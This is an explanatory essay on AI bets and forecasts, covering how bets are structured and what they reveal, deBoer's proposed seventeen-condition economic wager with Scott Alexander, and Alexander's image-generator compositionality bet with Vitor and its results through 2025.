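# Betting on future AI and analysing present AI: what each adds to a disagreement

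## What a bet on AI consists of, and why people make them

A bet on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between people who disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, or how they will affect jobs, science or human safety. Whoever turns out to be wrong loses a stake, usually money. Researchers and bloggers have made or offered such bets on image generators, on lists of tasks and on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term with several rival definitions). The practice is older than the systems now in use. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) lists computer chess, black holes and cold fusion among the subjects of scientists' recent wagers.

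Betting is one of several ways to handle a disagreement about the future. Someone can also publish a forecast, a statement about a future event with a probability or date attached. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine many people's probabilities without any trading. On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The parties can instead study what current systems do. A test may settle a dispute about a current system the same day, but people who disagree about 2035 have to wait or find a related question that can be settled sooner.

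### The parts of a bet

In 2010, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made a simple bet with the blogger Mike Shedlock. Caplan gave the terms on the economics site Econlib (2012). If the official, initially reported US monthly unemployment rate fell below 8.0% for any month up to June 2015, Caplan would win $100, and otherwise Shedlock would. In October 2012 the reported rate was 7.8%. Shedlock conceded, and Caplan declared victory.

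This example shows all the parts of a bet. The claim is that unemployment will fall, the deadline is June 2015, and the stakes are $100 on each side. The resolution criterion is the written rule that defines what counts as the event having happened, by when, and according to whom. The word "initially" matters in this bet because governments revise their statistics, and without it each man could have cited a different figure for the same month. The last part is the judge, which Caplan and Shedlock hardly needed because the government published the number and neither of them had any discretion over it. The terms were uneven in one respect, because Caplan could win in any month while Shedlock had to wait until the end.

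A second economists' bet shows how much care it can take to write the criterion. DeLong (2014), in *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*, reprinted his wager with the economics blogger Noah Smith. Smith would win if, over any twelve months between July 2012 and July 2015, core consumer prices rose more than 5% and unemployment averaged at least 6%, each measured by a named data series. The unemployment condition presumably excluded inflation that comes with a booming labour market, which the two were not arguing about. If Smith won, DeLong would owe him dinner at a Berkeley pizzeria plus 49 times the price of Smith's meal, in dollars or, if the pizzeria no longer took dollars, in whatever it did accept. The currency clause is a joke, but a stake does have to be worth something in the circumstances in which it is owed.

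Both bets used a data series to test a wider disagreement about economic theory. Turning such a disagreement into something checkable is known as operationalisation. The result is a proxy for the claim people care about, and it can be a poor one. Caplan, commenting on the pizza bet on Econlib (2013), pointed out that an economist with no theory at all would have made DeLong's prediction after looking at the market in inflation-protected government bonds. A DeLong victory would therefore do little to support Keynesian economics. Caplan wanted something "juicier", such as bets on growth conditional on what the government and the central bank did, where rival theories would predict different results.

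Bets on AI are harder on both counts. No statistical office publishes monthly figures on whether AI understands images. Somebody has to choose the system, the images, the questions, the number of attempts and the passing mark, and somebody has to assess the results, so the judge matters far more than in Caplan's case. Hanson's paper proposes paying judges a fee out of the money at stake and letting them return a verdict in percentages, so that a ruling 98% in favour of a claim pays 98% of the prize. A later and better-funded panel could hear appeals, with traders betting in the meantime on whether the verdict would stand.

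### Odds, prices and probabilities

Suppose Ann stakes $30 against Ben's $70 that an AI system will pass a certain examination by the end of next year. She gains $70 if the system passes and loses $30 if it fails. If *p* is the probability of a pass, her average gain is 70*p* − 30(1 − *p*) dollars, which is zero when *p* is 0.3. This break-even probability of 30% is called the implied probability of the bet, and it equals her stake divided by the sum of the two stakes. Even stakes imply 50%, odds of 1 to 4 imply 20%, and the 50-to-1 odds that DeLong gave Smith imply about 2%.

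The implied probability lies between the two bettors' own estimates and need not match either. If Ann thinks a pass is 50% likely, she expects to gain $20 on average at these stakes. If Ben thinks it is 10% likely, he also expects to gain $20. They would both have accepted odds implying any probability between 10% and 50%. An onlooker who takes the bet at face value learns only that Ann's probability is above 30% and Ben's is below it.

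A market price comes from the same kind of bet among more people. In Hanson's example, John and Mary each give $5 to a trusted third party to bet on whether it will rain on Monday. In effect, each has paid $5 for a slip worth $10 if they are right. A bank could sell the two slips, "$10 if rain" and "$10 if not rain", as a pair for $10 without risk, because exactly one will pay out. People can then trade the slips separately, and if the rain slip sells for $3.20, the price amounts to a temporary consensus that the chance of rain is 32%. Anyone who disagrees has a reason to trade, buying if they think rain is more likely, which pushes the price up, or selling if they think it is less likely.

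A contract's price only approximates the chance of the event. A contract that pays out in ten years ties up the buyer's money, which distorts its price, and some people buy contracts as insurance. One commenter in a GreaterWrong thread about bets and beliefs gave the example of investors who hold bonds and would lose money if interest rates rose. They might pay extra for a contract on higher rates, and the price would then overstate the chance. Others in the thread answered that traders would notice the high price and bet against it. That is partly right, but people who sell insurance expect to profit from it, so the price could stay somewhat too high.

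### The case for betting

Hanson, who later became an economist at George Mason too, built his argument on a complaint about universities. Academics, he wrote, are "rewarded mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". Peer review favours the popular and the eloquent, and someone who held an unfashionable view that later proves correct gains little from being able to say so. What he wanted was a way of staking reputation in which credit is conserved: those who are wrong lose what those who are right gain, and a person who is right against the crowd gains more than one who is right along with it. Bets at suitable odds have that property. (Forecasters who would rather not use money can keep a similar account in "bits", a score for how much more probability one of them gave to what happened.)

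The idea had a precedent around 1651, when the chemical physicians, whom the established physicians kept out of the British schools, challenged their rivals to divide 200 or 500 sick poor people by lot, treat half each, and count the funerals, with 300 florins deposited on both sides. Hanson's favourite case is Alfred Wegener, the meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930. His theory was accepted in the 1960s. Wegener could have offered a small bet at 1-to-4 odds if there had been a market in the theory. Instead of ignoring or ridiculing him, his opponents would then have had to accept that the theory had a 20% chance, or put up money to push the figure down towards the "impossible" they were claiming.

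Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objected that betting on scientific hypotheses adds no evidence, since few of the people who trade on one will have run an experiment and the rest contribute only their opinion. Hanson had tried to answer this objection with an invented laboratory that spends about $300,000 on measuring the mass of a particle. The market puts the chance of a high mass at 4%, and the laboratory's secret result puts it at 0.1% at most. The laboratory bets against a high mass, publishes its result, persuades the other traders, and sells its bets for a gain of $400,000, which covers the cost of the experiment. Real markets are rarely deep enough to allow such large bets.

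Markets that have already been settled are better evidence of whether bettors' opinions carry information. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) describes a project in which Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Before the repeats, they ran a prediction market on which findings would hold up, and the traders predicted the results very well. This suggests that the opinions of people who know a field can be quite informative. But an experiment was already planned for each question, so everyone soon found out how accurate the opinions were.

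The best-known slogan in this literature is the title of a 2012 Marginal Revolution post by Alex Tabarrok, another George Mason economist, *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*. Just before the US election that November, Nate Silver, whose election model appeared in the *New York Times*, offered the television host Joe Scarborough a $1,000 bet that Barack Obama would win. According to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, Scarborough had called Silver a partisan "joke" for putting Obama's chance at 73.6% when Scarborough thought the race was 50-50. The newspaper's public editor scolded Silver and said the wager would help those who painted him as partisan. Tabarrok answered that a good bet does the opposite. If Silver believed his model, which then implied odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, he should have been willing to take either side at those odds, and a coin toss could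 have picked the side for him. The newspaper could even hold back part of his salary and bet it without telling him which side it had taken until after the election. A forecaster in that position has no financial interest in who wins and a strong interest in being accurate. The slogan means that a bet costs someone who is bluffing more than someone who is sincere, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

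Tabarrok later argued, in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, that betting, as a tax on loose talk, also reduces the supply of it. He quoted the blogger Adam Ozimek, who had noticed how much online writing conveys an attitude without making a definite criticism, and who thought that settling the terms of a bet forces people to make a specific claim. This benefit does not depend on who wins, or even on whether the bet goes ahead.

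Caplan's version is the most demanding. On Econlib he calls his position modest. He argues that bets clarify what people are contending and make being wrong more costly, that one bet proves nothing but is some evidence, and that a long record of wins is a strong sign of good judgement. He then adds that people who refuse to bet show that deep down they do not know what they are talking about. But in his "Bettor's Oath", which he quotes in Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, he promises not to shame opponents he has beaten.

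A record of wins partly reflects the bettor's opponents, though finding people who will ignore public odds is a kind of skill. When Caplan announced his victory over Shedlock, he also reported a new $100 bet, at even odds, with an opponent who expected Mitt Romney to win the 2012 election. Caplan had first shown the man the odds on Intrade, a prediction market of the time, and the man bet anyway.

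### Do bets show what people believe?

Smith replied to Tabarrok's slogan by pointing to two bets he had made on opposite sides of the same question. DeLong had bet him at 50 to 1 that inflation would stay under 5%, and Smith had made the same bet with Patrick Chovanec, giving only 25 to 1. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would win 50 dinners' worth from DeLong and owe Chovanec 25. If it did not, he would lose one dinner and win one. He could not lose overall, so the pair of bets did not reveal what he expected. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (Smith, 2013) explains that this is an extreme case of something ordinary, since people may bet to offset other assets they hold. Someone with cash in the bank might bet on inflation as protection, and someone who dreads a candidate might bet on her as consolation. The GreaterWrong commenters gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who bet against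 the black holes he had spent his career studying.

Smith also said that people bet out of ego, for fun, or to posture in public. He said he took the high-inflation side of DeLong's bet largely to publicise how low inflation was, and to have an excuse for pizza. Attitudes to risk also affect which bets people accept. The break-even sum assumes a person who cares only about the average outcome, but a cautious person may refuse a bet that favours them, and a gambler may accept one that does not.

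Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger at Marginal Revolution, summed this up in a tweet that Smith quotes, saying that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing." In a Marginal Revolution post, he compared small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team. He suggested looking at whom people married and how they spend their money and time to learn what they really think. He also feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas, since people would stop thinking aloud. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, published on Bet On It, Caplan partly agreed, but said the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when others offer sound criticism.

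Caplan has the stronger argument about portfolios. In his Bet On It post *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, he observes that nobody can look at a stranger's investments and work out the stranger's opinion on economic policy, let alone on whether there is life elsewhere in the universe. Most people hardly touch their investments, and even Nobel laureates in economics admit to investing by rules of thumb. People keep their affairs in separate mental compartments, so to learn what someone thinks about a question you have to make them attend to it, which a bet does. Tabarrok adds that Smith's trick is hard to copy, because most bets concern something no one else is trading. He once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and nobody sells insurance against an expert's answer. Many bets on AI are also hard to hedge, although a bettor who works at an AI company, or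 owns shares in one, already has a large stake in the outcome.

Refusing to bet is weaker evidence than Caplan makes it. Another writer on Econlib compares the demand to schoolboys daring a friend to pull a girl's ponytail and calling him a coward when he refuses, though he may only be polite. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, sides with Tabarrok on the slogan but grants Cowen that much of the payoff from betting is pride. He also notes that a well-known writer gets far more challenges than an obscure one and may be tired of them. Accepting a bet is still decent evidence that a person means what they say, and better evidence when the stake is noticeable and the person has no other interest in the result.

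### What small payments do to stated beliefs

Political scientists have used opinion surveys to test whether stakes change what people say. When asked about facts, such as whether unemployment rose, supporters of the president's party give rosier answers than its opponents. The two groups may really believe different things, or they may be giving answers that favour their side without believing them.

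*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments. In the first, part of a large election survey in 2008, one group answered factual questions with no reward. The other group answered the same questions, and each correct answer improved their chance of winning a gift card in a raffle (Marginal Revolution, *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay*, 2013). The second experiment, in 2012, recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and also paid some of them for answering "don't know". Paying for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half, and paying for "don't know" cut it further. Caplan, who had argued for years that weak incentives make voters irrational, wrote in Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that effects this large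 surprised even him.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked each of two nationally representative samples five economic questions, on matters like the unemployment rate and the federal debt. In 2004, 618 people completed the survey, and a randomly chosen group of them could earn $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people completed it. A third of them could earn $2 per correct answer, and another third received no money but read a message on the screen saying that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Each question had a time limit to discourage people from looking up answers. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in the direction that flattered the respondent's own party, minus the percentage that were wrong in the unflattering direction.

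| Group (party supporters only) | Wrong, flattering | Correct | Wrong, unflattering | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both surveys, ordinary questions | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 |
| Both surveys, paid | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 |
| 2008 only, ordinary questions | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| 2008 only, paid | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| 2008 only, appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |

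Payment removed nearly half of the bias across the two surveys, though the margin of error on that drop is wide. A polite request worked as well as $2 an answer (last row), so the money may not be what counts in a bet. People who read the request leaned much less towards their own party, but they were wrong about as often as before.

For half of the 2008 sample, the researchers mentioned President Bush in the questions, and there the effect of the incentives fell by about half. The drop could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that a partisan cue in the question encourages people to cheer for their side. The incentives also made a difference only among people who knew a fair amount about politics, since respondents who knew little had no more accurate answer to give. It seems reasonable to expect that a stake on the future of AI can likewise reduce some of the posturing but cannot supply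 knowledge that nobody has yet.

### Why a forecast is harder to argue about than a present fact

The answers to the survey questions were already in government tables. Two people who disagree about whether a current AI system can fix a certain kind of software fault are in nearly as good a position, because they can run the system and examine the same output, though they may still dispute whether the test was fair. If instead one says there is a 60% chance that AI will do most office work by 2035 and the other says 10%, they have nothing to run. No observation available today shows either number to be wrong, and the outcome in 2035 won't either, since things with a 10% chance do happen.

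Each person bases their percentage on assumptions about how fast the technology improves, what limits it and how quickly firms adopt it, but usually doesn't state them. Two people can therefore agree on a figure for incompatible reasons, or differ because of one unstated assumption that would have been worth discussing. The terms of a bet can also be ambiguous. "Office work", "most" and "do" are all open to interpretation, and "AGI" is much more so. Hanson's scheme requires a well-posed question with a few possible answers, and he admitted that nobody had checked how many old scientific controversies ended in agreement. In its defence, he argued that peer review also needs an arbiter and struggles with the same subjects.

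The remaining problem is that feedback can be slow. Caplan had his answer in two years, but Wegener's took about half a century. Until results arrive, forecasters cannot check how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen (their calibration), and the eventual loser has no occasion to reconsider. A market helps somewhat because its price can move with each piece of news long before the deadline, and Wegener's children could have sold his bets at a profit. But this works only if traders agree on which news matters, and the two sides often disagree about that.

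These difficulties suggest a hypothesis that can be tested against recent disputes about AI. A forecast produces a useful argument when the parties explain the reasons behind their numbers, mean the same thing by their words, and can find a crux (a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side) that something observable will settle fairly soon. Without those conditions, a forecast only sets one opinion beside another, and a stake or a market price makes the opinions more exact and sincere without giving anyone a reason to change their mind. It would count against the hypothesis if a bet made without stated reasons still changed the loser's mind, or if people who shared definitions and had early tests didn't change their views at all.

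## Freddie deBoer's demand for present evidence and his wager offer to Scott Alexander

In February 2026 the American essayist Freddie deBoer wrote in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that he would take extreme claims about AI seriously "when you can show them to me now" and would ignore claims about what somebody believes will happen. In the same essay he offered to bet Alexander on a prediction about AI. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had bet on AI image generators before. DeBoer called him a signatory of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, but Alexander had already written in *Open Thread 412* that he rewrites some drafts for the group behind the scenario and does not represent it.

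### The argument for present evidence

DeBoer thinks that journalists and technologists who make extraordinary claims about AI, such as the end of work, exponential economic growth or machines that turn on humanity, owe extraordinary evidence. In his view, well-known columnists have reversed this burden of proof and treat anyone who doubts an imminent upheaval as the one with something to prove. He answers that "tomorrow will be mostly like today" is always the safest assumption.

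DeBoer's main precedent is the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA, about which eminent scientists made what he calls wild predictions. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) summarises an interview he gave a few days after the essay. In it, he recalled a distinguished geneticist telling his high-school class in 1998 that the project would eliminate the job of doctor within ten years. He also argued that the internet and the smartphone reshaped culture but left American productivity and economic growth close to their mid-1990s rates.

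The genome story is good evidence that respected experts can badly overestimate how fast a discovery will change an occupation. But it is a single case, and deBoer picked it because the forecast failed. To learn how often such forecasts fail, someone would have to collect comparable past forecasts, including those that came true.

DeBoer distrusts the forecasters as well. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by sometime between June and September 2025. Months after that period ended, deBoer wrote that no serious person believed AI was writing even half, and that Amodei had an immense stake in investors believing that AGI would arrive soon. That stake is a reason to check Amodei's claims, but it doesn't make them false. DeBoer also gave no count of how much code AI was writing, though that is a question about the present.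 As evidence that the systems have no model of the world, he mentioned a chatbot that invented a pool hall for patients at a high-security psychiatric hospital, and he invited readers to substitute their own favourite example. An anecdote like that shows that such errors happen, but not how often or whether they are becoming rarer.

DeBoer had little hope of persuading anyone. He called writing about AI "thankless and pointless", planned to stop for at least a year, and offered the wager because he saw no other way left to get people to take scepticism seriously.

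### The seventeen conditions

DeBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy in the next three years, with payment due on 14 February 2029. He mentioned no odds, so the offer reads as a bet at even stakes. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer as saying he chose economic statistics because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable", whereas people can redefine AGI endlessly. *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, reproduces the bet's seventeen conditions. DeBoer wins only if all of them hold on the final date.

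The table lists each condition with the rough expectations of two imagined people. The believer expects AI to replace much office work by early 2029, and the sceptic expects ordinary economic change. BLS is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's agency for employment data.

| Condition for deBoer to win | The believer expects | The sceptic expects | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
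| Unemployment at most 18% | A steep rise, possibly past 18% | 4–6%, more in a recession | Only in an extreme case |
| Labour force participation at ages 25–54 at least 68% | A fall of some points | Little change from about 84% | Hardly |
| No single BLS occupational category loses 50% or more of its jobs | Several do | No broad group does, but a small occupation might | Yes for broad groups, poorly for small ones |
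| Real GDP between −30% and +35% of its February 2026 level | Fast growth, perhaps below the limit | About +6% | Only in an extreme case |
| Productivity growth at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | A breach, if AI replaces staff while output grows | 4–8% over three years | Yes |
| S&P 500 share index between −60% and +225% of its February 2026 level | A large rise | Ordinary gains, or a crash in AI shares | Hardly |
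| Average inflation between −2% and +18% a year | Perhaps falling prices | 2–4% | Hardly |
| Median Fortune 500 profit margin between 2% and 35% | Higher margins, within the range | Little change | No |
| Five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | More concentration, below the limit | Little change, or less concentration | Hardly |
| Professional and business services jobs down by at most 35% | A sharp fall, possibly past the limit | A few per cent either way | Yes, if firms replace people quickly |
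| Jobs of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers together down by at most 45% | As above | As above | Yes, if firms replace people quickly |
| Median real wage in computer and mathematical jobs down by at most 60% | A fall, though those who keep their jobs may earn more | Roughly flat | Hardly |
| College graduates' wage premium at least 30% | A narrower premium | Slow drift | Hardly in three years |
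| Gini coefficient (inequality on a scale from 0 to 1) below 0.60 | A rise | Little change | Hardly in three years |
| Top 1% receive less than 35% of income | A rise | Little change | Hardly in three years |
| Top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | A rise, through AI shares | Little change | Hardly in three years |
| Median household income down by at most 40% relative to the mean | A fall, well short of 40% | Little change | Hardly in three years |

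Most of the limits are so wide that the believer and the sceptic would both expect them to hold. Growth of 35% in three years means more than 10% a year, and a 225% rise in share prices over the same period means about 48% a year. One trader on Manifold refused to bet for this reason. He argued that growth just short of the limits would be unprecedented and would support Alexander's view of AI, yet deBoer would win the bet.

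DeBoer defended the width of his limits in a comment on Kling's post. Unemployment had reached 15% only five years earlier, for reasons unconnected with AI, and he found it hard to set limits that a non-AI catastrophe would not break. A bet that two people did agree on shows the same difficulty. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD*, a sceptic about short AI timelines staked $2,000 against $1,000 that US unemployment would not pass 8% in 2027. The stakes imply a one-in-three chance that it will. An 8% limit is much closer to where believers and sceptics differ, but, as one reader objected, an ordinary recession could push unemployment past it.

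The productivity condition handles this problem better. Suppose that over the three years unemployment rises from 4% to 15% because AI has taken over the work, while output grows by 2% a year. Employment falls by about 11% and output rises by about 6%, so output per worker rises by about 20%, which is deBoer's limit. In an ordinary recession output falls along with employment, so productivity changes much less. Mass replacement of workers by AI could therefore trigger this condition before unemployment reached 18%, while a slump alone would be unlikely to. For comparison, TBPN Digest gives productivity growth of 2.7% for 2025, and three such years would add up to about 8%.

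The condition about occupations is the riskiest for deBoer. The BLS publishes figures both for broad groups and for hundreds of narrow occupations, and he didn't specify which he meant. Kling warned him that he could lose over a tiny sub-category that shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, and a Manifold trader suggested interpreters and translators as a candidate. If narrow occupations count, deBoer could lose the bet even if the economy otherwise looked exactly as he had predicted.

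In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* estimated the chance of deBoer meeting each condition separately. They put the occupation condition lowest, at 71%, followed by productivity at 78%, two others at 85%, and GDP at 86%. If these five were independent, his chance of meeting all of them would be only about 34%. In February, traders in the market on the whole wager had put his chance of winning at 61%. The dates differ, but the gap suggests that traders expected the conditions to fail together in the same few scenarios.

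Certifying the result in February 2029 would also be somewhat difficult, because deBoer named no source for the Gini coefficient, which depends on the definition of income, and the government normally publishes a year's inequality figures the following September. Caplan's bet with Shedlock ruled out this kind of dispute.

A reader on the forum LessWrong, zeshen, sided with deBoer on every condition of the bet except the one about occupations (*zeshen's Shortform*), while predicting that AI models would keep beating benchmarks faster than even the most optimistic people expect. So someone can expect extremely fast technical progress and still want deBoer's side of the bet.

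### Alexander's reply

According to TBPN Digest, Alexander balked at three years and proposed ten instead, and as of 18 February they had not agreed on terms. The summary gives deBoer's side at second hand and isn't fully reliable. It attaches the 15% unemployment rate to the 2008 financial crisis, but deBoer's own comment places it five years before the wager, during the pandemic. DeBoer called the counter-offer a motte-and-bailey, meaning a bold claim that is swapped for a modest one when challenged. He argued that if people really believed what they said about AI, 18% unemployment would not look like an extravagant figure.

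In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, Alexander defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimated what he calls the diffusion gap, the time between AI being able to do those jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gave a 25% chance that this gap would be less than three years and a 50% chance that it would be less than ten. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s.

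On these numbers Alexander had no reason to accept a three-year bet at even stakes. Half of knowledge work could pass to AI by February 2029 only if AGI came almost at once and then spread unusually fast. If the date of AGI and the speed of its spread are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by a gap of under three years is about 6%, and even then the change could take until the end of 2030. Alexander might also have won on a smaller event, such as the collapse of one occupation, but at even stakes he needed a better than 50% chance overall. At the 61% that Manifold's traders gave deBoer, a fair bet would have been about $3,200 from Alexander against deBoer's $5,000.

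A wager between Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, shows how to write terms for someone who thinks an upheaval is possible but not probable. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in some year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky therefore breaks even if the chance of output reaching either limit in those twenty years is one in six. But Caplan judges whether it is plausible that output reached either limit, so Karnofsky has to trust him.

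DeBoer's suspicion still has some basis. Alexander had helped to write and promote AI 2027, so its readers could reasonably have expected him to bet on an earlier date. In June he said he mostly deferred to his co-authors' current timelines, which were longer than the scenario's. But his June figures came four months after the offer, so they don't prove what he thought when he asked for ten years.

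The side someone takes in the bet reveals little about their view of AI. Kling would have taken deBoer's side while rejecting his view. He gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, but said that many or all of the benchmarks would fall within six or eight years.

DeBoer and Alexander do not seem to have discussed the reasons for their positions. They got stuck on whether the period should be three years or ten, and deBoer treated the longer period as an evasion when he could have asked why Alexander wanted it. The reason was how long firms take to adopt a technology. In his June essay, Alexander argues that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used at most jobs, that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way, and that regulation is the strongest reason to expect delay. DeBoer's argument about the internet and smartphones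 concerns much the same question, so they could have had a useful disagreement about it.

### A reader's bet on Alexander's timeline

Alexander's June essay drew a bet offer that did lead readers to give their reasons. One reader argued that if AGI had a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year, and invited Alexander to risk $1,000 to win $3,000, the break-even odds for a 25% probability. Other readers objected that the challenger had ignored the diffusion gap, and one calculated the joint probability as about one in sixteen by 2030. Some suggested smaller or later tests, such as a 10% fall in knowledge-work employment by about 2030. Others doubted that employment would fall at all, since tasks AI could not do might become more valuable and firms might hire more people to do them.

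The original challenge treated AI's ability to do the work, firms' adoption of it and job losses as a single event. Readers distinguished these because the proposed bet was specific enough to be visibly wrong. Ozimek saw this benefit in settling the terms of a bet.

### Is "show me now" a good rule?

DeBoer's rule protects people from a lot of nonsense. Anyone can check a claim about what a system does today, while a forecaster who turns out wrong in ten years usually faces no consequences. A student in that 1998 classroom who followed the rule would have ignored the geneticist and rightly gone on to medical school.

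The rule also excludes warnings about anything that has not happened yet. An engineer who finds that the cracks in a dam widen every year can show people the cracks but not the flood, and by the time she can show them the flood, it is too late to leave the valley. The same is true of any harm that arrives quickly or takes years to prepare for. A government that waited for 18% unemployment before planning for job losses would start planning after the losses. Alexander's essay gives an extreme case, a point after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. By the time anyone could demonstrate that this point had been reached, it would be too late to act. None of this makes a particular warning true, but the rule provides no way to tell sound warnings from unsound ones.

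DeBoer's own position also fails the test. "Tomorrow will be mostly like today" is a prediction, and he offered to bet $5,000 on it. He supports it with evidence from the past, such as the genome forecasts and decades of steady growth figures. That is a sensible way to argue, but it relies on a past record continuing, and so does Alexander's argument. Alexander uses a graph published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The graph shows exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Every point on it comes from a test already run, so the points are present evidence in deBoer's sense, and only the extension beyond the last one is a forecast. The dispute is then about which record is the better guide to the economy of the next decade.

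There are good objections to relying on either one. Computer programs became much stronger at the board game Go between 2015 and 2017, but this was very weak evidence about general intelligence. zeshen expects benchmarks to become "increasingly disconnected from reality" even as scores rise. Alexander lists ways the METR trend could break, including a shortage of computing power around 2028. The growth statistics have the opposite weakness, because they average over the whole economy and may be slow to show a change that begins in a few occupations. Productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the past decade's average of 1.4%. DeBoer was cautious about reading much into this, which is reasonable after a single year, but an early sign of such a change would look the same.

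A better rule would ask forecasters to show the observations behind a forecast and say what they expect to see next if it is right. Alexander can do this fairly well for the claim that AI systems are completing longer tasks. His support for the step from longer tasks to half of all jobs is much weaker, mainly a comparison with the personal computer, and a sceptic can challenge it without waiting until 2029.

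## Scott Alexander's three-year bet on image generators

Anyone with access to a new system could test Alexander's earlier bet on AI before its deadline, which was not possible with deBoer's offer. Alexander's bet began in June 2022, soon after the AI company OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from a written description (a prompt). DALL-E 2 drew well but did not follow instructions accurately. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath, most of the shapes and colours appeared, but in the wrong places. When he asked for a stained-glass woman with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half human and half raven. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts and the relations between them.

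Alexander expected such problems to go away with "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor disagreed. He thought the mistakes showed that DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world, and that a real solution would be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general AI. He offered to bet and asked for suggestions on how to word it.

Alexander based his bet on how language models had improved. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, had published lists of simple prompts that OpenAI's language models got wrong. In *My Bet*, Alexander put the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It answered between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were marked, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on those that the original GPT-3 had failed. He used Marcus's exact wording and then tried a similar example each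 time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's. He predicted that within a year or two a much bigger but otherwise similar image model would fix DALL-E 2's mistakes too. But he admitted that this record did not refute Marcus, since programmers could have repaired any particular fault in ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, without bringing it closer to intelligence.

### The terms

On 1 June 2025, the two would give five prompts to the best image generator that either of them could get access to, with Alexander deciding which was best. The prompts described these scenes:

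1. In stained glass, a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. In an oil painting, a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat.
3. In digital art, a child rides through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. In a 3D render, an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. In pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball.

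The system would draw each scene ten times and pass a prompt if at least one image was correct in every detail. Alexander would win $100 if the system passed at least three of the five prompts, and otherwise Vitor would win $100. If they disagreed about the images, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern would judge.

The terms set a strict standard for each picture but required few correct ones. If a system draws any of these scenes correctly one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, it has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten images and about a 77% chance of passing three or more of the five prompts. Even a system that succeeds only 7% of the time has a roughly even chance of winning. Soon after agreeing to the bet, Vitor noticed that taking the best of ten images favoured Alexander, but Vitor kept to the deal.

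### Three years of attempts

Alexander scored some of the attempts himself. Raters at Surge AI, a company that provides human evaluation of AI systems, scored others.

| Date | System | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | Alexander | 3 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge's raters | 1 (cat) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | Surge's raters | 2 (cat, farmer) |
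| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge's raters | 0 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (Google) | Alexander | 3 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

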